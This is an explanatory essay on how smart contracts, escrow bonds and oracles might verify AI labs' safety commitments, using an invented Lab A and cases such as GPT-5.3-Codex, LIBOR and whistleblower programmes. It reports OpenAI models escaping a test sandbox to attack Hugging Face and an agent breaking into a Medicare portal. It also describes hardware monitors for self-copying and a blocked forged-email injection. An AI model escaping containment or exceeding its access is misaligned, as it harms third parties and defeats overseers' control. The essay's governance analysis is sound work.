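# How an automated agreement could verify that an AI lab kept its safety commitments

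## Why can an automated agreement not see for itself whether a lab kept its promise?

In an automated agreement, a computer program carries out a payment or penalty once someone reports that a stated condition has been met. The best-known kind is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it by fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single owner can alter an entry or hold up a payment. In *Regulating AGI*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro dates the idea of smart contracts to 1997, when Nick Szabo described contracts that hardware or software would enforce in place of the law. Smart contracts now run financial products and betting markets in cryptocurrency. Several researchers have suggested using them for a harder job, holding AI developers to safety promises.

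AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, already make promises in published safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key part of these frameworks is "if-then commitments", in which a lab promises to respond in a set way if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Many such promises are voluntary. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) also describes as voluntary. A voluntary promise would carry some weight if the lab had already handed over money that it would lose by breaking its word.

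### Lab A and its bond

In an invented example with illustrative figures, Lab A is about to train a large model. It promises not to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training, a common measure of a model's scale) until a named outside evaluator has run an agreed biological-misuse test and the model has scored below an agreed limit. The test measures how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

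Lab A backs the promise with a $500 million bond, which it puts up in advance and loses if it breaks the promise. Until the matter is settled, the money is in escrow, meaning that a third party, or in this case a smart contract, holds it where Lab A cannot reach it. Breaking the promise would be worth $300 million to Lab A, perhaps because the lab would reach the market before a rival.

Lab A loses its $500 million bond only if the program receives a report of the breach. In that case the breach is a bad bargain, since Lab A gains only $300 million from it. If the program receives no report, Lab A keeps the $300 million and gets its bond back as well. (How large a bond has to be when detection is uncertain is a separate calculation.) Once Lab A has released the model, it already has the $300 million, so a false report of "no breach" is worth the full $500 million to it. The bond that deters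 a breach therefore also gives Lab A a reason to corrupt whoever reports on it.

Handling the money is the easy part. The program can hold $500 million for years and pay it out on the appointed day without a lawsuit, and Lab A cannot negotiate an extension. Programming errors lose people money, and Omohundro notes that many organisations therefore pay for formal verification, a mathematical check that the code does what its specification requires. But this check cannot show whether the information given to the code is true.

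### The oracle problem

A contract on a blockchain can't look up outside facts for itself, because every computer on the network runs the same contract and has to get the same result. Otherwise, their copies of the ledger would no longer match. *Oracles*, a guide in the documentation of the Ethereum blockchain, explains that the network therefore only handles true-or-false questions that it can answer from data already on the ledger, such as whether an account's owner signed a transaction or whether the account holds enough funds. If a contract fetched an exchange rate from a website, the rate could change between one computer's request and the next, and the computers could end up with different records of who owned what.

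The contract that holds Lab A's bond can confirm the balance, the date and the signature on a message. But the events the promise covers happen in a data centre, in an evaluator's office and on the servers that deliver the model to customers. Someone or something, usually called an oracle, has to report those events to the ledger. An oracle can be any person, group, device or procedure that supplies an automated agreement with a fact about the outside world.

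*Oracles* includes a sample contract that relies on reports from three accounts specified in its code. The contract accepts an answer as soon as two of the three have submitted the same one. Suppose that for Lab A the accounts belong to the evaluator, an accounting firm and a university. The contract can verify with certainty that two of them sent "no breach", but it cannot test whether a breach occurred.

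People in the field call this the oracle problem. Encyclopedia.pub traces the phrase to a Reddit post that predates Ethereum's smart contracts. Smart contracts are appealing because they don't require the parties to trust anyone, but adding an oracle means that everyone has to trust the oracle. Encyclopedia.pub also points out that a more valuable contract gives its parties more reason to compromise the oracle, and *Oracles* warns that paying a reporter for correct answers does not guarantee honest ones. A feed of exchange rates can draw on many independent sources, but Lab A may be the only source for the number of operations in its training run.

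A missing report is a problem, just as a false one is. The evaluator might never file a report, because Lab A withheld access or because the two could not agree on terms, so the contract needs to say what happens to the bond in that case. If the bond is returned, Lab A has a reason to obstruct the evaluator. If it is forfeited, anyone who can block the report can cost Lab A $500 million.

Cryptography helps with part of this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies might serve each other, describes oracles that can show which website a piece of data came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Some designs also keep the rest of the data private. In the survey's example, a borrower proves to a lender that her bank's website gives her a credit score above 700, and the lender learns nothing else about her. A lab worried about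 trade secrets could use such a design to prove that its internal records show a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold, without revealing any other detail of the run.

Lab A's case differs from Alice's in an important way. Alice's proof is worth something because the bank wrote the record, whereas Lab A writes its own. Allen and colleagues make clear that this sort of oracle can confirm where data came from but not whether it is true; a weather site may be wrong about the rain in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good stand-in for trustworthy data, which is fair for weather but a much weaker argument for a company reporting on itself with $500 million at stake.

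A bank or law firm holding the bond under an ordinary escrow agreement would need the same facts. A human escrow agent can at least phone the evaluator, ask for documents and notice when an answer sounds odd, while a smart contract acts on whatever input its rules accept.

### Who has proposed such agreements

The most ambitious proposal tries to do without penalties by blocking violations before they happen. Omohundro argued in 2014 that smart contracts could help to keep AI systems within legal and safety rules, and later developed the idea with the physicist Max Tegmark. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provable contracts", which use secure hardware to check that an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. In the version in Omohundro's *Regulating AGI*, each participant submits a proposed action with a mathematical proof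 that it obeys the contract, and the action goes ahead only if a small program finds the proof valid. A proof can be very hard to find but takes little computation to check, and Omohundro points to a 708-line program that checks proofs in the formal language Metamath. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine building such contracts into AI chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines. A chip could then run only programs that had a proof of compliance, so a lab could not use it to break its promise.

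That would suit Lab A's case well, but the hardware doesn't exist. Tegmark and Omohundro list a framework for it among the open challenges. They also list "provably valid sensors", because an attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video, and they suggest checking several sensors against one another. Their scheme still has the oracle problem at the point where a sensor turns a physical fact into a digital reading.

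A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, comes closer to the Lab A arrangement. It proposes holding donors' money for AI safety in escrow until a lab supplies cryptographic proof of how it used its computing power. Registered identities for chips and measurements of electricity use would expose undeclared machines. A program in a sealed part of the hardware would monitor the model for forbidden behaviour, such as attempts to copy itself, and a violation would freeze the funds within milliseconds. A reply to the post objects that philanthropic safety money mostly goes to academics, nonprofits and small research teams, while the frontier labs pay for their safety work out of revenue. Conditions on donations would therefore miss the companies that matter most. The objection seems right about donations, but it does not apply to an agreement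 in which the lab stakes its own money. The lab would need a reason to sign such an agreement, however, and the incentives the post suggests (faster access to capital, cheaper insurance) are small compared with $500 million. The reply also calls the verification of computing power "extremely promising", chiefly as a tool for governments.

Most of the remaining proposals would bind AI systems and leave the companies alone:

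- *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) imagines AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, running AI companies and committing not to build models above certain capability thresholds without safeguards, so long as others do the same. It also concedes that smart contracts are inapplicable without a reliable digital connection to the relevant facts.
- *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing resources and forfeit them on violating a contract, and leaves the detailed design to later work.
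- *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) observes that a smart contract cannot judge a complex piece of work and would have an AI judge return a pass or a fail.
- Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, considers smart contracts and escrow for deals between a lab and an AI system that may be scheming against it. There the AI is the suspicious party, since the lab controls everything the AI reads and could fabricate a signed contract.

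Brief searches of news, the web and research papers in December 2026 found no AI lab that had put money in escrow to back a safety commitment or tied such a commitment to a smart contract. The searches could have missed a private agreement.

### Blocking an action and reporting an event

Software can stop some breaches before they happen, so those promises don't need anyone to report misconduct. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most complete account of how this could work. Its system places an AI agent inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which controls every tool the agent can use to act on the outside world. With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the action, as long as the outside world stays within the limits of an agreed model. The Airlock performs the action only if the proof passes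 its check.

In the paper's worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. A second request returns the same 5 because the first verdict stays on record. When a forged email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, that request fails too. Once the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, the agency receives the fee, and the family cannot withhold it.

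Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even for a hostile agent, given certain assumptions, and a computer has checked their proofs. They have yet to measure whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough in practice. For Lab A the assumptions matter more. One of them links the Airlock's records to reality:

$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \mathit{Safe}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the actual state of the world, $s$ is the Airlock's record of it, $\rho(w,s)$ means that the record describes the world correctly, and $C(s)$ means that the record satisfies the contract. The formula guarantees safety only where $\rho$ holds, and no proof about the record can establish that $\rho$ holds. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a proof can show only that a system matches its mathematical description, so checking that description against reality requires other means.

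Suppose Lab A stored its finished model in something like an Airlock, which would publish the model only on receiving a passing score signed by the evaluator. This would help by blocking one route to a breach. But the guarantee also assumes that the agent, here Lab A, has no other way to act, and Lab A has its own buildings, staff and computers. It could keep a second copy of the model and release that one. It could also declare a large model to be a small one, because training ended before the Airlock held anything. The signature would prove only that the evaluator signed, not that the model tested was the one in the Airlock or that the evaluator ran the whole test.

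Ciliberto and colleagues allow for deposits and automatic refunds where records can establish that something went wrong. Where the available observations cannot reveal a failure, they write, the parties need additional evidence or must knowingly accept the risk. Most of Lab A's promise concerns events that the available observations cannot reveal, so its bond is only as reliable as the reports about them. The possible reporters differ in what they can see and in what might tempt them, or the people behind them, to lie. "Token holders" in the table are owners of a cryptocurrency who vote on disputed facts, with votes weighted by the amount each has staked.

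| Possible reporter | What it can see | What a false report might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A itself | Nearly everything: training logs, test results, release plans | The return of a $500 million bond after a breach |
| Lab A's employees | Whatever their own work exposes to them | A safe job and valuable shares for hiding a breach; a reward or revenge for inventing one |
| Token holders | Public evidence and whatever the two sides submit | Bribes, or winnings on side bets about the outcome |
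| A second computer that repeats part of the work | Whether the training or test steps that Lab A hands over give the stated results | A bribe for its operator, or a fee for work the operator skipped |
| Chips and data-centre sensors | Activity on the machines that carry them | Nothing for the device; up to $500 million for Lab A if it can tamper with the readings |
| An AI judge | The documents in front of it | An undeserved verdict for whoever slants the documents or influences the model |
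| An auditor | The records, systems and staff that Lab A opens to inspection | Further paid work from Lab A |

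## Which safety commitments can be turned into a question with a clear answer?

Whoever reports to the program that holds Lab A's bond has to give an answer the program can act on, usually yes or no. The answer confirms or rejects a compliance claim, which is a statement that a lab kept or did not keep a commitment. Some commitments are easy to turn into a question with a clear answer and others are very hard, depending mostly on what a person would have to know to judge whether the lab kept them.

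| What the claim concerns | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity | Training took no more than 10^26 operations | Complete training logs and records of chip use | No, they can only estimate |
| An event | The evaluator ran the agreed test before release | The evaluator's dated, signed report and the release date | The release date, yes; the report only if someone publishes it |
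| A result | The model scored below the limit | The full results, the test conditions and proof of which model sat the test | Only what the lab or the evaluator discloses |
| A state | Only approved staff could copy the model | Access records and inspections over the whole period | Rarely, since labs keep security details secret |
| An absence | The lab carried out no undeclared training run | An account of every chip the lab owned or rented | No |
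| A judgement | The safeguards were "adequate" | An agreed standard, or the verdict of a named person | Sometimes the verdict, seldom the grounds for it |

Lab A's promise combines several of these. The number of operations determines whether the promise applies to a model, and the test and the score determine whether Lab A kept it. The promise also depends on the absence of undeclared models, which wouldn't appear in any of the paperwork. Finding one undeclared training run would disprove that absence, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it.

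Commitments about events are the easiest to turn into a clear question, because a signed and dated document can record the event. Commitments that depend on judgement are the hardest, and safety frameworks contain many of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous areas. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards meet this standard, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Some of the framework's thresholds look numerical but also depend on judgement. For example, one threshold is met if a new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time that "equivalent progress" took in 2024, and people who agree on all the dates could still disagree about what progress was equivalent.

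### A number that outsiders cannot check

A count of training operations ought to be the easy case, because it has a true value that leaves little room for opinion. Outsiders usually estimate it by multiplying four figures:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose Lab A trained its model for 120 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The total would be 8.3 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, which is too few for the promise to apply, and 1.04 × 10^26 at 50%, which is enough. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run would still need the utilisation, which only Lab A can measure, to tell whether the promise applied.

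On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Lab A were in Anthropic's position, a reporter relying on public estimates could have raised a false alarm, costing the lab $500 million for breaking a promise that never applied to its model. The correction came from Anthropic itself, so outsiders who use it are relying on the company's word. Measurements on the chips might one day be more reliable than either public estimates or a company's own account.

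### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Wording can cause as much trouble as missing data. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The same row of the framework's table mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, but only in the column that describes the risk, where it follows the phrase "in conjunction with". The column that lists the required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition.

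The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only where High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together. OpenAI believed that this model lacked long-range autonomy.

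The text supports the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the text unambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. OpenAI found the passage uncertain, and an outside summary from before the dispute also hedged. That summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cyber models but adds "probably".

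Clearer wording would not have ended the argument, because OpenAI's reading depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy, which outsiders had no way to determine. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it has no robust test for this and relies on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests showed no such autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove its point.

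OpenAI had come close to conceding that the safeguards were not in place. It monitored internal use after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The answer therefore depended almost entirely on whether the requirement applied.

The system card raises another difficulty for a contract, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level. The model had passed the company's three warning tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution. A bond covering models that "reach" High might not have applied to it. Changing the wording to models the lab "treats as" High would have covered it, but would also have given the lab a reason to be less cautious next time. Traders on the betting market Polymarket have had similar disputes over the wording of the questions that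 determine payouts.

### What California's law adds

By the time of the release, a California law applied to OpenAI's framework. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A large developer is one with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

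Like Lab A's bond, the law enforces a promise the lab wrote for itself, but the sums are far smaller. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A single maximum penalty is one three-hundredth of the $300 million Lab A stands to gain. Only the state attorney general can sue under this section, so a watchdog that thinks it has found a breach can do little except publish its findings.

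The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Searches in December 2026 found no action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, although a confidential inquiry would not have shown up. Ten months after the accusation, the public has no official answer on whether OpenAI broke its own framework.

The office did take legal action against OpenAI over a separate incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53's duty to report incidents did not apply. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The office served a subpoena at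 the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

The lawsuit rests on older and broader law than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. According to Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, the state seeks $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, a court order to stop the practices, and the surrender of profits. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found,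 and that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, even a state attorney general struggled to get the facts, and a group of token holders would have no subpoena power. They also couldn't rely on what labs tell the state under SB 53. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill exempts incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from public records requests.

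### Promises that change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a limit in August 2025 that looked easy to apply. As Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model carries out tasks by itself. A list of covered models, agreed beforehand, would have spared everyone the argument.

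The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one point from the limit. Gallagher calls this figure an "honesty rate", but it falls within the limit only if it measures lying, so a rule needs to state whether a higher score means more honesty or more lying. When a result is this close to the limit, it also matters how many times the lab ran the test and which run counts.

Google's case depended on which model powered its Deep Think mode. The company's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released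 Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which seems plausible but is unconfirmed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Kaplan said Anthropic made the change because it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

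Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second, separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. "Anthropic's safety commitments" could therefore mean either document. Gallagher, a critic, describes the second as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

A contract that enforced "the lab's current safety policy" would have held Anthropic to a weaker promise in March 2026 than in January, and a lab could escape its bond by editing a web page. The contract therefore has to specify the document, the version and the date. It can also store a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. Contracts with other labs need this too. OpenAI said it would spell out its intended meaning in later versions of its framework, and The Next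 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its safety rules after its agents' escapes.

If the text can't be changed, a rule written in 2025 may suit the models of 2027 badly. Karnofsky's point about pressure also applies more strongly when money is at stake. A lab that cannot revise a threshold, and would lose $500 million by releasing a model above it, has a strong reason to conclude that its model is just below the threshold.

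### When a low score means silence

Even with a fixed text, a reporter who works from public evidence must decide how to judge a company that publishes nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which graded 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included no criteria for whether a company had met them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one.

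They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. They gave a company a 1 on an indicator if they found documents showing that it did what the indicator describes, and a 0 if they found none.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024, less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average for that was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

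The 11 companies may still have guarded their models. Only one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment never suited them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, but they think it fair to judge public promises on public disclosures. Splitting the commitments into yes-or-no questions also left some room for judgement. For example, a scorer must decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

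When a lab doesn't disclose its security arrangements, as when a report is missing, an automated agreement must either return the bond, which rewards silence, or take it, which punishes the lab for keeping those arrangements private. It is better to make disclosure part of the promise. For instance, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. Anyone can check whether the report appeared on time, even if they can't tell whether it is true.

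### Writing a resolution rule

A resolution rule is the text that says what counts as a breach, which evidence counts and by what date. Suppose that Lab A's published framework said only that it would not release highly capable models until it had adequately tested them for biological risk. "Highly capable", "adequately" and even "release" are open to argument. The promise behind Lab A's bond is already much tighter, and a full rule for it, again with invented details, might run like this:

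- Lab A loses the bond if, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations before the named evaluator has signed a report giving that model a score below 30 out of 100 on version 2 of the biological-misuse test. A higher score means more help to someone making a weapon.
- Lab A releases a model when it lets anyone except its own staff and the evaluator use it, for any purpose. A trial with ten customers is a release. A theft is not.
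- The count of operations includes all training that shaped the released model, including later fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model that Lab A built it from.
- The evaluator runs the test once, with the model's safety filters off, and puts a hash of the model file in the report. If Lab A trains the model any further, it needs a new report.
- The evidence consists of the evaluator's report, training records signed by an agreed auditor, and the public record of the release. Press reports and outside estimates of computing power can start an inquiry but cannot decide it.
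- If Lab A releases a model without signed training records, the model counts as above the threshold.
- If the evaluator closes or withdraws, a named substitute takes over.
- Anyone may submit evidence until 31 March 2028, and the answer becomes final on 30 June 2028. Changes to Lab A's framework after the signing date have no effect.

Under this rule, xAI's argument about coding models would fail, and the hash would show whether a release like Deep Think was the model the evaluator had tested. The rule also eases the problem of the missing report. Lab A gains nothing by obstructing the evaluator, because it is not allowed to release a large model without the report. Someone who blocks the report can delay the release, but Lab A keeps its bond as long as it waits.

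The rule is clear partly because it leaves out much of what the vague sentence covered. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations needs no test, although by Kaplan's account some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26. The rule also doesn't cover internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing. It misses biological dangers that version 2 of the test fails to measure, and Lab A could train a model to do badly on that test specifically. The parties still had to judge what "adequately" meant, but they did so when they chose the test and the number 30, before anyone had seen the model. Lab A would do well to keep the vague promise in its framework, where critics can still hold the lab to it in public, and to stake the bond on the narrower one.

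## Can the lab's own reports and its employees supply the facts?

Lab A's staff already know nearly all the facts the resolution rule depends on: how many operations the training run took, which file went to the evaluator and who used the model before its release. No outsider could collect those facts as easily. But Lab A has the most to gain from lying, since a false finding of "no breach" would save its $500 million bond. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries.

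Self-reports still have some use. Lab A has no reason to confess to a breach that never happened, so a confession is believable. A report of "no breach" is very weak evidence, because a dishonest lab would send one too. The agreement could encourage confessions by taking less of the bond from a lab that confesses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, does something similar. Its settlements in the year to September 2026 gave companies meaningful credit for reporting themselves, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The discount would have to be modest, though. If confessing let Lab A keep $200 million of its bond, the penalty would only equal the $300 million it gained from the breach.

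### What a signature adds

Lab A cannot alter a signed and dated statement afterwards or deny having made it, though the statement can still be false. If internal documents come to light in 2029, anyone can compare them with what the lab signed in 2028. The comparison works best when the statement is specific. A single invoice might contradict "The run took 9.1 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips between 3 March and 1 July", while "Lab A complied" could lead to the kind of argument OpenAI had over GPT-5.3-Codex.

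By 2029, however, the program would have returned the bond, and it has no way to get the money back. Any punishment would have to come from a court, under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance or under ordinary fraud law. Requiring a named executive to sign would help. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to certify their financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. That law does not cover a standalone statement about a training run, but an agreement could copy the idea. The executive who signed for Lab A would receive only a small part of the benefit of a lie, through shares or a bonus, but would carry much of the legal risk.

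### LIBOR

Financial contracts have already relied on self-reported numbers. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders and traders wrote it into mortgages, company loans and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on some other price or rate). Estimates of their total value ran to $300 trillion or more. When LIBOR changed, the payments changed with it, and neither side had to agree that the new figure was right.

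Each working day, a panel of banks stated the rate at which they could borrow just before 11 a.m. For much of the period the dollar panel had 16 members. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest rates, then averaged the remaining eight. This excluded an extreme figure from a single bank, but one bank could still move the average slightly. If a bank among the middle eight lowered its rate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among them, the average would fall by 0.005 points. That single submission would be worth about $125,000 on $10 billion of derivatives tied to the three-month rate.

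Banks distorted their answers for two reasons. Some traders held derivatives that would gain from a slightly higher or lower rate, and they asked the colleagues who made the submissions to adjust them. The UK's Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 such requests at Barclays about the dollar rate, the earliest in January 2005. During the financial crisis, a high borrowing rate became a sign of weakness, and banks reported low figures to look healthy. This second motive was unrelated to the contracts. Lab A might likewise have a reason to adjust its count of operations, because investors, rivals and regulators would also be interested in it.

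In April 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* published doubts about the rate, and a Barclays employee told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not posting an honest figure. The first large settlement, in which Barclays paid about $450 million, came only in June 2012. That was more than seven years after the earliest of those requests, and the contracts had kept paying out on the distorted numbers in the meantime. UBS agreed to pay $1.5 billion that December and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015, and the total across all banks reached roughly $9 billion.

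Prosecutors also found it hard to prove that anyone had lied, because the banks were answering a hypothetical question. In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government had not shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the submissions were genuine. Lab A's rule is better in this respect because it depends on how many operations the lab used, not how many it would have needed.

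Regulators first tightened the supervision of LIBOR and then replaced it. Most versions ended in December 2021 and the main dollar ones in June 2023. The dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, worth more than $1 trillion a day. Both parties to each loan have their own record of its terms. Lab A's nearest equivalents would be other companies' records, such as invoices for chips and bills for rented computing power and electricity. These are harder to fake than the lab's own logs but much less precise. An electricity bill can show that the machines were busy, but not whether they were training the model or serving customers.

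### Eighty-three days

A lab can also fail to report an incident because it has not noticed it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later.

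OpenAI took 83 days to report the breach to the agency. For up to 54 of those days it apparently did not know about the breach, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

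Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the breach for good, which makes the delay more worrying for an automated agreement. If Lab A broke its promise on the last day its rule covers, a report that took 83 days would arrive only eight days before the deadline for evidence, and a slightly slower one would miss it. The agreement could require Lab A to report within, say, 72 hours of discovering a problem, but someone would then have to establish when the lab discovered it, and often only employees know that.

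### Paying insiders to report

Insiders also helped with the LIBOR investigations. In October 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, awarded nearly $200 million to one whistleblower, whose lawyers linked the award to the Deutsche Bank case.

The SEC runs a similar programme and sets out its rules in the *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities collect. It comes from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties, so harmed investors do not pay for it. Figures from WilmerHale and from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) show that total awards vary widely from year to year.

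| Year to 30 September | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The averages overstate the typical award. Wang reports that by August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's money, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Anyone deciding whether to risk a career on a report faces a long wait and a small chance of a large award.

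The programme also needs staff to sort good tips from bad. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The SEC denied awards to 275 claimants and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. A smart contract could not do that sorting. It could require a deposit with every report, but that would deter employees with little savings as well as the two people who sent thousands of tips.

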